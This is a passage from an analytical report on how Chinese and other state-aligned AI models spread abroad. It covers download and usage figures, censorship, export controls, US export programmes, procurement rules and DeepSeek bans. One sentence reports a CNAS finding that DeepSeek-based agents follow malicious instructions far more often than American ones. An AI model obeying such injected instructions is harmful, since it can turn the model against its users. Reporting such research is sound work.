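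At least one studio became less accommodating. In a 2019 trailer for *Top Gun: Maverick*, the Taiwanese and Japanese flags were missing from the hero's jacket. The Chinese company Tencent, which had planned to invest in the film, pulled out, and the flags were back when Paramount released it in 2022. The film earned almost $1.5 billion without a release in China. One film can't establish a pattern, but this case is consistent with the idea that an importing state has influence only as long as exporters expect to make money there.

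### Readers, owners and the state

American newspapers can be used to test who decides on slant when the government does not. Gentzkow and Shapiro scored the slant of 429 daily papers by comparing their wording with the language of Congress. In 2005, for example, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

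The politics of a newspaper's local market explained 22% of the differences in slant between newspapers in the same state. Ownership explained about 4%, too little to distinguish from zero. After accounting for where newspapers were sold, two with the same owner were no more alike in slant than two with different owners.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also checked whether newspapers had shaped their readers' politics instead of following them. They predicted each area's politics from its church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which a newspaper's slant is unlikely to have changed, and got a similar result. They estimated that a typical paper would lose about 18% of its variable profit by moving a moderate distance from its most profitable slant, although this figure is imprecise. Within the same city, right-leaning papers sold better in the more Republican postal districts, so readers could evidently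 recognize a paper's slant.

This finding suggests that a commercial owner whose AI models have customers in many places will tend to give each place the politics its customers want. It is much weaker evidence about state-aligned models, because a developer that breaks its government's rules may lose its licence to operate, which is worse than losing 18% of its profit. Gentzkow and Shapiro warned that their results may not apply where the press is less free or the state owns more of it.

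They also noted that owners may still control coverage of the few subjects they care about most. Other researchers had found that newspapers covered the US Telecommunications Act of 1996 more favorably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. A measure of slant averaged over all subjects would barely show this effect. Chinese models may follow the same pattern, with answers that suit local users on most subjects but fixed positions on Taiwan or the Communist Party. A single left-right score for a model would not reveal the state's control over those subjects.

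### State media and commercial exports

Governments have also produced news for foreign audiences, but few people have chosen to watch it on television. The Russian state channel RT had well under 0.1% of television viewing in Britain before it lost its licence there in 2022. RT did much better on YouTube, where it passed a billion views in 2013, but many of its most popular videos showed disasters and accidents, such as the 2011 tsunami in Japan.

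China's international channel, CGTN, had more than 100 million followers on Facebook by 2021. Follower counts are a poor measure of audience because people can follow a page without reading it. In a study published in 2018, Herman Wasserman and Dani Madrid-Morales found that few of the university students they asked in Kenya and South Africa used Chinese media.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, can reach readers who haven't chosen it as a source. It offers stories to foreign newspapers and agencies free or at low prices, and in 2019 Italy's main news agency, ANSA, began to distribute Xinhua's stories in Italian. Editors with small budgets run these stories alongside other news. Chinese AI models can spread in much the same way when software companies build them into their products.

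Entertainment products have done far better than state news. TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, passed a billion monthly users in 2021. *Genshin Impact*, a fantasy game from the Shanghai company miHoYo, has earned billions of dollars since 2020, much of it outside China. The cultural discount has little effect on either product, because TikTok's users make its videos, mostly in their own languages, and *Genshin Impact* borrows its look from Japanese animation and has voice acting in four languages.

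These products still carried some political restrictions. In 2020, players outside China noticed that the chat function in *Genshin Impact* blanked out words including "Taiwan" and "Hong Kong". In 2019, the *Guardian* published TikTok moderation rules that restricted videos about Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. ByteDance said the rules were no longer in use. Most players and viewers would never have encountered either restriction, and neither product lost its audience over them.

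The comparison between state news and entertainment suggests that a state's politics can spread further as a minor part of something people already want than as the product itself. The comparison is imperfect because RT and CGTN do not need to make a profit, and foreign regulators have taken both off the air in some countries.

### How far the comparison applies to AI models

People use models for work as well as for information, and the cultural discount on a task such as fixing a bug is probably close to zero. In the television example, a discount of zero removed the advantage of a large home market. Developers from smaller countries should therefore find it easier to compete in coding than those countries' film studios do in cinema, at least if they can raise the money for training. Using models for coding should also affect values less. If it is more like trade in raw materials than trade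 in films, the survey evidence gives little reason to expect it to bring people's values closer together.

A model can also answer in the user's own language, which removes one of the largest barriers in the trade data. A Chinese publisher has to pay for a translation before it can sell a novel in Brazil, but a Chinese model can reply in Portuguese at once. However, distance still reduced trade in music after delivery became almost free, and a model fluent in its users' language may likewise lack the knowledge of local schools, laws or jokes needed to suit them.

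The biggest difference between films and AI models is the buyer's power to alter the product. China could get films changed because studios wanted access to its very large market. A small country could not have done the same, but its government or companies can retrain an open-weight model themselves. Some of the original alignment may survive the retraining.

Newspaper readers could see a paper's slant and switch to another, which kept papers close to local opinion. Most uses of a model do not reveal its politics, so users put much less of this pressure on its developer. A model's user count does not show how many people see its political answers, just as RT's billion views did not mean that a billion people had watched its political coverage.

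## How widely open-weight models are used abroad, and why

A company can build a product on an open-weight model without its customers knowing who developed the model. Programmers download the weights from a public library or pay an online service to run them. Most of the evidence on how far these models have spread therefore comes from two American companies. Hugging Face hosts models for anyone to download and publishes download counts. OpenRouter, the forwarding service that CEIAS used for its tests, publishes how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) each model processes.

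### Downloads and derivatives

Chinese models lead on Hugging Face by all the main counts, but the size of the lead varies. In *The ATOM Report*, written for a project that campaigns for more investment in American open models, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026. Users downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times, the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times. A year earlier, the Chinese models trailed the American ones, with 97 million downloads to 177 million.

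Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models had 41% of the past year's downloads, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* puts the American share at 36.5%. Geopolitical Monitor gives much lower shares of 17.1% for China and 15.7% for the United States in 2025.

The difference probably comes from models that have no clear nationality. According to Hugging Face, about half of all downloads are of models made by individuals and scattered groups. Including those models in the total as a separate category lowers every country's share. China's lead over the United States is similar either way, at 12% on the higher figures and 9% on the lower ones. On Lambert and Brand's figures the lead is 59%, probably because they leave out image generators and programs that only search or classify text, two categories in which older American models remain popular.

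Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. In February 2026, developers based 69% of new derivative models on Qwen, and 70% on Chinese models of any kind. Qwen's lead has since grown. In August, Fortune (2026) put Qwen's downloads at 3 billion, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026.

The number of Qwen derivatives depends on the definition. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. Alibaba told Fortune in August there were more than 300,000. At the start of December, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's latest report, put the number at over 170,000. Many derivatives are barely used, so Lambert and Brand exclude those with five downloads or fewer, along with copies that only change the file format.

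Download counts are also a poor guide to how many people read a model's answers. Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests the model's files, so a software company whose automatic tests fetch a small model every hour adds thousands of downloads a year. A bank can serve a million customers with a large model it downloaded once.

Most downloads are also of small models. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and larger models are usually more capable but cost more to run. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which summarises Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads where the size is known, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. People mostly use the smallest models for jobs such as searching and tagging documents, where it hardly matters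 how a model answers questions about Taiwan.

### Tokens and spending

Token counts measure use more directly, but OpenRouter's figures can seem to conflict. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models handled 72.7% of tokens among the ten most used open models in January 2026, up from 2.8% fourteen months earlier. That share excludes closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), is the best source on all models for the earlier period. From November 2024 to November 2025, Chinese open-weight models handled an average of 13.0% of each week's tokens, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Closed models from outside China handled 70%. The two sets of figures are compatible, because open models had about a third of all tokens by late 2025, and 72.7% of a third is 24%, which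 is between the 13.0% average and the peak of nearly 30%.

The Chinese share then grew quickly. In the week ending 22 November 2026, OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that six of the nine most used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion of those tokens, or 53%. The three American models in the top nine handled 9%, and models outside the top nine handled the rest. One DeepSeek model accounted for 31%. These figures are based on the developer's country, so the Chinese share may include some models with closed weights. A year earlier, only one Chinese model had been in the top nine.

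OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. In late 2025 it processed about a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's developer service averaged 8.6 trillion a day that October, according to a16z's *The State of AI*. Even if Chinese open models had 30% of OpenRouter's traffic, that would have equalled only 3.5% of OpenAI's. OpenRouter's customers are also probably more willing than most to try a cheap new model, because they chose a service that makes switching easy. On Vercel, a service for web developers, open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

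Measuring use in tokens also favours cheap models, because the same budget buys more tokens. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, found that Anthropic's Claude models took the largest share of OpenRouter customers' spending in most kinds of task. For programming, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1% and DeepSeek's most popular model 5.2%. Chinese developers' models are used a great deal on OpenRouter, but they receive a much smaller share of the spending.

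### Which countries use them

The download figures don't show where downloaders live, and they include some use inside China. The languages used on OpenRouter are a partial guide to location. In the period Aubakirova and colleagues studied, only 5% of OpenRouter's tokens were in simplified Chinese, compared with 83% in English. Even if Chinese open models had handled all the Chinese text, it would have made up well under half of their traffic. Programmers in China may write to models in English, but much of the use is probably foreign.

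In January 2026, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in any of these countries, so the estimates are weak evidence of which chatbot people there would choose if they had both.

Africa offers a fairer comparison because ChatGPT is available in most of the continent. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek use there was two to four times as high as in other regions. It attributed this to the chatbot being free and to promotion through Chinese companies such as Huawei. In North America and Europe, DeepSeek's share was low. Microsoft sells a rival chatbot and has to infer other companies' use from its own data, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

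DeepSeek's political alignment is strongest in its own app, which has its largest market shares in countries where the main American alternative is unavailable. The alignment is weaker in the weights, which programmers download in places where they could easily have chosen an American model.

### Uneven success

Many Chinese models attract few users abroad. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release. But a month after release, it had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 at the same age, and under 5% as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

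Raw totals also make it hard to compare large models with small ones. Lambert and Brand adjust for size and age with a score:

score = downloads since release / downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age

A score of 1 means the model is keeping pace with the tenth most popular model in its size class. Two American models did exceptionally well.

| Model | Developer | Score after 7 days | Score at a later date |
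|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | 19.2 | 20.3 after 180 days |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia, US | 17.0 | 11.0 after 60 days |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu, China | 5.9 | 7.4 after 90 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | 1.6 | 9.6 after 90 days |
| MiniMax M2.1 | MiniMax, China | 4.2 | 0.8 after 90 days |

The scores are not strictly comparable across size classes, and GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 are in a larger class than the two American models. But the scores do show that many developers will adopt a good American open-weight model when one is available. Part of China's lead may reflect how few such models American companies released in 2025.

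Earlier leaders lost their position quickly. European models, mainly from the French company Mistral, were the base for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4% in February 2026. The share based on Meta's Llama fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11%. Among the leading open models on OpenRouter, Llama's share of tokens dropped from 37% to zero in seven months, while a new model from the phone maker Xiaomi reached 27% in about a month.

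Early exporters of open-weight models have so far not shown the lasting advantage that Disdier and colleagues' data suggested for early exporters of cultural goods. Changing the model behind an app can take a programmer minutes, while people take years to acquire a taste for a country's novels or films.

Closed models have kept some of their customers longer than open-weight models have. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active in the fifth month. DeepSeek had no comparably stable group, although some of its users left and later came back, perhaps after trying alternatives.

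### Russian and Gulf models

Governments outside China have also backed models, or have close ties to the companies that make them, but these models are used much less abroad. GigaChat comes from Sber, Russia's state-controlled bank, and YandexGPT from the country's largest search company. Both companies have publicly released some weights. But if Microsoft's estimate for Russia is even roughly right, they face strong Chinese competition at home, where ChatGPT is absent.

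Abu Dhabi has tried harder to reach foreign users. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon in May 2023, and the model topped Hugging Face's ranking of open models. The licence at first required a royalty from businesses that earned more than a million dollars with Falcon, but the institute dropped the royalty within days. Jais, an Arabic-focused model from the Abu Dhabi company G42 and its partners, followed in August 2023. K2 Think, released in 2025, is based on Qwen and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

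Early attention to Russian and Gulf models did not lead to lasting use on the scale of Qwen or Llama. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of May 2026, and none of the 70 is Russian or from the Gulf. To make the list, a model needed 30 million downloads in the class of seven to nine billion parameters, and 3.8 million in the largest class. No Russian or Gulf developer was among the ten largest open-weight developers on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025 either.

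These lists could miss some use. Lambert and Brand chose which models to follow, and their regional totals cover only the United States, China and Europe. A ministry's use of Jais on its own computers would appear in neither the downloads nor the token counts. But if Falcon or GigaChat were popular with programmers worldwide, it would probably show up in at least one of them.

The failure of these models to catch on is evidence of the limits of state support. Abu Dhabi had money, computing power and permissive licences, but it did not match the steady stream of new models from Chinese developers, who also compete fiercely with one another. Hugging Face finds that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so a developer that releases nothing for half a year can expect to lose most of its audience.

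### Why developers choose Chinese models

Price is the most obvious reason. 凤凰网 reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in a test of web page design. Zhipu charged $4.40 per million tokens of output, while Anthropic charged $50. The price gap is usually smaller for the best models. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* put the strongest open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index of ability, at 60% of the price.

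Low prices alone do not attract many users. Aubakirova and colleagues compared all the models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. At that rate, a model at half the price of another would be used about 4% more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost five times as much as a popular DeepSeek model and still processed twice as many tokens, while some models that cost almost nothing had hardly any users.

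This comparison probably understates the effect of price because it doesn't hold quality constant, and cheap models are often worse. The rise of cheap Chinese models on OpenRouter during 2026 suggests that price matters a great deal once a model is good enough for the job.

Many companies now send difficult reasoning and important code to an expensive model and routine requests to a cheap one. 龙 cites a June 2026 UBS estimate that about 60% of companies limit their AI spending in some way, and describes this sorting as one of the main methods. A company that does this can use Chinese models heavily and still rely on an American one for its hardest problems.

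Licences matter to anyone who wants to alter a model or sell a product based on it. In August 2026, 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* reported that over 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters had fairly permissive licences. American developers have made use of these licences. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. Some were fine-tuned, while others were only compressed, converted to another file format or adjusted for particular hardware.

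Qwen also comes in many sizes. Alibaba has released more than 460 models, so a student with a laptop and a company with its own data centre can both find one that runs on their hardware. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen has 44% of downloads among models under 10 billion parameters. DeepSeek concentrates on very large models and has 47% of downloads among those above 250 billion parameters.

Running a model locally gives users control over their data. Geopolitical Monitor raises concerns about a Chinese AI company whose terms allow it to store personal data in China and apply Chinese law to its service. A hospital or ministry that downloads the weights can keep its records on its own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw the model or change it without warning. People who avoid a Chinese app because of these concerns may therefore still accept the downloaded model.

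There is less evidence about the role of language. Aubakirova and colleagues think Chinese open models have an advantage in translation, but 83% of OpenRouter's tokens are in English, so its traffic is weak evidence about users of smaller languages. Hugging Face finds that developers tend to use models from their own region, partly because these models represent their languages better. In February 2026, three South Korean models were on the site's trending list at the same time. Good local models could therefore limit the use of Chinese models in countries able to build their own.

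Most of these reasons are inferences from prices, licences and traffic, since few researchers asked developers why they had picked a model. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, also lists efficiency, capability and cost as the main attractions for foreign developers. None of these sources identifies agreement with the Chinese government as a reason.

### Whether censorship puts users off

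Wenhao Ma argues in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have built models that compete on the world market. He says this has proved wrong the many observers who expected censorship to hold Chinese models back abroad when Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in 2023. The download and token figures support his main point that a model can carry the Chinese government's restrictions and still become one of the most popular in the world.

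An East Asia Forum article from summer 2026 gives a less favourable account of China's prospects, citing distrust among foreign users and falling downloads of Chinese apps. The two accounts can be reconciled. App downloads reflect the choices of ordinary people, who may have read about censorship or data collection, and whose governments may have restricted the app. Most of the growth on OpenRouter comes from programmers, who can use a Chinese model without installing a Chinese app.

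However, DeepSeek might have had even more users without censorship, and the figures cannot rule this out. Measuring the loss would require comparing models that match in price and ability but differ in their politics, and such pairs are rare. Distrust may also reduce use through companies' purchasing rules. Hugging Face notes that Western organisations increasingly look for commercially usable alternatives to Chinese models, which would help explain the enthusiasm for gpt-oss.

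How people use these models explains much of the tolerance. Aubakirova and colleagues sorted a sample of OpenRouter requests from May 2025 onwards by subject. Programming and other technology made up 39% of the use of Chinese open models, and role-play, in which the model acts as a character in a story or game, made up about 33%. Role-play and casual chat accounted for over two thirds of DeepSeek's use, while programming made up 40–60% of Qwen's.

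The study suggests that role-players like open models because their content filters are often looser. On OpenRouter as a whole, about 15% of role-play was classified as adult content. Some people may therefore see a Chinese model as less censored, because they care about restrictions on sex and violence and don't ask about political topics such as Tiananmen Square.

This pattern fits the theoretical prediction that state-aligned models can sell well where little of the work involves politics. It is only a partial test, because the study does not report Chinese models' share of questions about news, history or government, which should be lower than their share of coding if the theory is right.

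There is little evidence so far that users abroad want models that share the Chinese government's politics, but those politics don't prevent them from using the models for most technical work. A Belarusian who cannot sign up for ChatGPT and a Californian programmer who sends routine code to the cheapest capable model both add to DeepSeek's usage figures. Neither chose it for its position on Taiwan, although the Belarusian is more likely to encounter that position because chatbot users can ask about any subject.

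## How governments promote and block models

Governments influence the range of models available to programmers who pick the cheapest capable one. They subsidise some models, package others for sale to foreign ministries, set conditions on what their own agencies buy, and stop certain models from entering or leaving the country. In the earlier illustration, users weighed a model's quality and price against its political distance from them. Subsidies and export finance raise a model's quality or lower its price, while a procurement rule can change its political distance. A ban removes a model from users' options.

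### Chinese support for open models

China's government has encouraged open AI platforms since a 2017 national plan, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic relations with China. The governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each put millions into open-source AI. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half. The state also subsidizes the use of models that are already cheap.

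The number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American number rose from 213 to 622. It is hard to tell how much of China's faster growth came from state support. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips and gain from improving one another's models, so they had their own reasons to publish. Subsidies can also pay for capacity that few people use. Luong notes that data centres in the three regions with cheap power were running at 20–30% of capacity.

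Since July 2026, President Xi Jinping has presented open models as part of China's foreign policy. In his first appearance at Shanghai's annual AI conference, he promised to support open-source models and to provide AI as an "international public good" (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*). China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization there. Many analysts see it as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals.

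In September, Xi made a more specific offer to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. He promised an open-source AI community, joint work on developing and applying language models, and AI seminars and training courses, according to Xinhua's *Highlights of Xi's remarks on BRICS cooperation* (2026). India, which hosted the summit, had not yet responded when Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026) reported the offer. Foreign users have so far gained much more from the model weights that companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish than from such promises. Anyone can download these weights without joining a Chinese-led organisation.

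Open release tends to make competing models more similar. American organisations built most of their recent large open models by adapting Chinese ones, so developers in both countries now work from some of the same weights. The BRICS community could have the opposite effect if its members standardised on Chinese models and stopped testing others, but it is too new to have shown this.

### Limits that Beijing is considering

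China may stop publishing its best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that the commerce ministry had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. The report relied on unnamed sources, who said the limits might apply only to future models.

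On 16 October, the Chinese government publicly proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. The proposal would bar companies from exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or agents built for national defence. It could also restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

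The draft has large exceptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover access through websites, apps and developer services, and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. The draft also exempts technology that companies have already released as open source, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The size threshold would also affect few downloads, because most downloads are of far smaller models.

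The draft is therefore stricter about weights than about the services built on them. If Beijing used the licences to hold back its best weights, foreign users could use those models only through such services, and could no longer retrain the models to change their politics. The commerce ministry gives other reasons for the controls, mainly national security and the risk that someone will use AI to write malware.

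Early signs suggest that the controls will be permissive. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) relays a post from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) quotes wording more modest than "approval", which states that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, released their models openly and licensed them abroad. The account also argued that the list is meant to draw boundaries, not simply to restrict exports. The account has reason to reassure foreign customers, but two completed releases are better evidence than a general promise.

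### American export packages

President Trump signed an order in July 2025 to promote exports of the American AI "stack", meaning everything from chips to finished applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) explains how the Commerce Department has carried it out. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", has replaced "AI" in the programme's name.) Companies had to form groups and offer a package with hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, security and applications. American diplomats then present the packages to foreign governments and customers as a menu. The sellers of a chosen package get faster export reviews, priority in talks between governments and priority referrals for federal financing.

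*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reports that the department had received 78 applications from sellers by July 2026, three times as many as it expected. Officials warned that they lacked the staff for so much commercial diplomacy. The department named the first 33 groups on 16 November and planned to accept applications for single deals, without a full package, from 30 November.

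Full packages are a weaker push towards separate blocs in practice than on paper. A ministry that buys its chips, models and applications together would find it hard to replace one part, but the actual bundles are looser. Salesforce's package can run other companies' models as well as its own. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal for tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and a buyer can run Qwen on American chips unless the contract forbids it. The requirements Stan lists don't cover how the models answer political questions.

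In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worry that the government will simply approve deals the industry would have made anyway. If that happens, the programme would have little effect on which models people use. The first packages are less than a month old, so it is too early to tell from sales whether they are right.

The US government has also blocked exports of American models. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, the most advanced models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that both would return, though a week later Mythos was still open only to some trusted American organisations. The interruption was short,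 but it gave foreign customers a practical reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, since no government can switch that off remotely. The episode probably encouraged separate supplies of AI more than any export package has discouraged them.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

On the same day in July 2025, Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Under its "truth-seeking" principle, a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. Under its "ideological neutrality" principle, a developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. One of the order's examples was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the American founders.

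A vendor can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing information such as its system prompt, specifications or test results to the agency. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the rules and did not fix the problem, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued detailed guidance telling agencies to obtain basic documents about each model, give users a way to report bad answers, and update their purchasing policies by March 2026.

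The order's supporters can argue that a government should not pay for software that distorts facts to suit an ideology. Critics object that the order's definition of neutrality is political. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of dogma, and lists ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, but no comparable ideas from the right. A developer that wants to keep its contracts might therefore correct a left-leaning slant more eagerly than a right-leaning one.

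The rule's effect on models sold abroad depends on how developers comply. Unlike China's standard, the American rules set no pass mark for the model's own output and apply only to what agencies buy, so a vendor could comply by giving agencies a separate system prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell special government versions of their products. But a company that retrained its main model to satisfy federal buyers would also change the answers users get in Brazil and Kenya, as some film studios changed the worldwide version of a film to suit China.

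Some indirect evidence suggests that the order had a wider effect. In the four months after it, OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of political bias in their general models. But both had other reasons to do so, because customers of different parties also dislike bias, so the timing is only weak evidence that the order prompted the tests. A better test would be to ask the federal and foreign versions of a company's models the same political questions, before and after the order. For now, the order's most likely effect is to push American models mildly towards one cautious style of answer. It probably influences their content much less than China's rules influence the content of Chinese models.

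### Bans on DeepSeek and other models

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of it becoming famous worldwide in January 2025. The table lists some of that year's main measures as the authorities first announced them.

| Place and date | What the measure covered | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, January | The service for all users in Italy | Inadequate answers about how it handled personal data |
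| Taiwan, January–February | Government agencies | Data reaching China; censorship and bias |
| Australia, February | Federal government devices | National security |
| New York State, February | State government devices | Surveillance, data harvesting and censorship |
| South Korea, February | New downloads of the app, until April | Transfers of personal data without proper consent |
| Berlin, June | A request that Apple and Google remove the app in Germany | Unlawful transfers of personal data to China |
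| Czechia, July | Public administration | Data security and the Chinese state's access to data |

Five of the seven authorities cited only data or security concerns. Taiwan and New York also cited censorship, but they restricted only official use, and ordinary residents could still install the app.

Objections to how a model handles data and objections to its answers have different remedies. A company can fix a data problem. South Korea allowed downloads of DeepSeek again after the company changed its practices, and Italy similarly lifted a privacy block on ChatGPT after about a month in 2023. Users can also avoid the problem by running the model on their own machines. The Czech cybersecurity agency's warning exempted DeepSeek's open models if they ran locally without contacting the company's servers. Running a model locally does not remove political alignment from its weights, so an authority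 that objected to the answers would have to restrict the weights as well or require someone to retrain them.

Governments have occasionally blocked American AI over its content. In July 2025, a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Only the Turkish case was political, and it concerned particular insults more than the model's general outlook.

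Bans on government devices probably do little to split the market, because they affect few people and leave the weights available. DeepSeek's low use in North America and Europe could reflect a preference for ChatGPT rather than these bans. The complete absence of a major supplier seems to matter far more, since DeepSeek's largest estimated shares are all in countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT.

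### Competing arguments about values

*Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, argues that widespread use of Chinese models is a danger in itself. It says adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and embeds its ideology in foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". On this view, an American startup that builds on Qwen to save money spreads the party's ideology without meaning to.

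This is a plausible account of how Chinese models could spread political views, although much of their use has nothing to do with politics. CNAS's summary reports that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, which is a serious security weakness but not evidence of ideological bias. CNAS also asserts that Chinese models align more closely with the party in each new release. Confirming this would require running the same test on successive versions.

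CNAS's six recommendations are milder than its warnings, and none is a ban. They include publishing a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release, setting standards for how cloud companies test models from untrusted developers, and meeting monthly with allies. CNAS complains that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments, all late. It also writes that no Chinese AI developer had faced American sanctions since 2024, but Luong reports that the department put Z.ai on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

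In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) asks how competition between the United States and China could decide which values AI carries. Many American leaders assume that whichever country builds the best AI will spread its values automatically, as industrial Britain spread its language and institutions. Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that either country can get far enough ahead for this to happen, because Chinese developers trail American ones by months and even America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

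He puts more weight on the values that developers build into their products. He thinks that China has a clear plan for this and the United States does not, and that some American AI weakens democracy through deepfakes and targeted manipulation. He also takes seriously the possibility that rivals will agree on shared controls, as the United States and the Soviet Union eventually did on nuclear weapons. He recommends a national council to work out what democratic AI should be for.

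Drexel's main historical example partly undercuts his fear. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, and China turned it into a tool of surveillance and censorship. Other importing countries can presumably remake a Chinese model in the same way, especially when they have its weights. Drexel would answer that this takes effort, and that technology does not preserve anyone's values by itself. A small country may never make the effort, in which case the exporter's defaults remain.

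Drexel's proposal that the United States promote AI with a positive democratic vision is also hard to reconcile with the procurement order, which instructs developers not to build ideological judgments into their models. A developer could try to satisfy both by treating free debate and factual accuracy as neutral, but a government that censors the press would not consider them neutral. The Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia* notes that authoritarian governments already argue that their societies should not have to accept Western values built into AI.

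The Chinese government bases its case on equality between states. President Xi told the summit that "international rules must be written by all countries" and defended noninterference in countries' internal affairs (Xi, 2026, *Cementing the Foundation for BRICS Cooperation*). At the Shanghai conference, he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". Chinese state media accuse Washington of trying to build an "AI Iron Curtain".

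Cheap models that anyone can alter support this case, as does Washington's order on Fable and Mythos. The October draft weakens it, because a technology is less of a public good if exporting it requires a licence. The commerce ministry replies that the draft targets no country and that most AI technology will remain free to export. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who add that companies can still export restricted technology if they follow the rules. Washington defends its own controls in a similar way. China also requires any foreign company that serves the mainland public to follow its content rules, so its market is less open than the one it asks others to maintain.

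### Importers that want both suppliers

Many importing governments want good AI at a low price and would prefer not to choose between the United States and China. Abu Dhabi arranged to buy large numbers of American chips, while developers there built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen. Abu Dhabi could not combine the two if either exporter required buyers to get all their AI technology from it.

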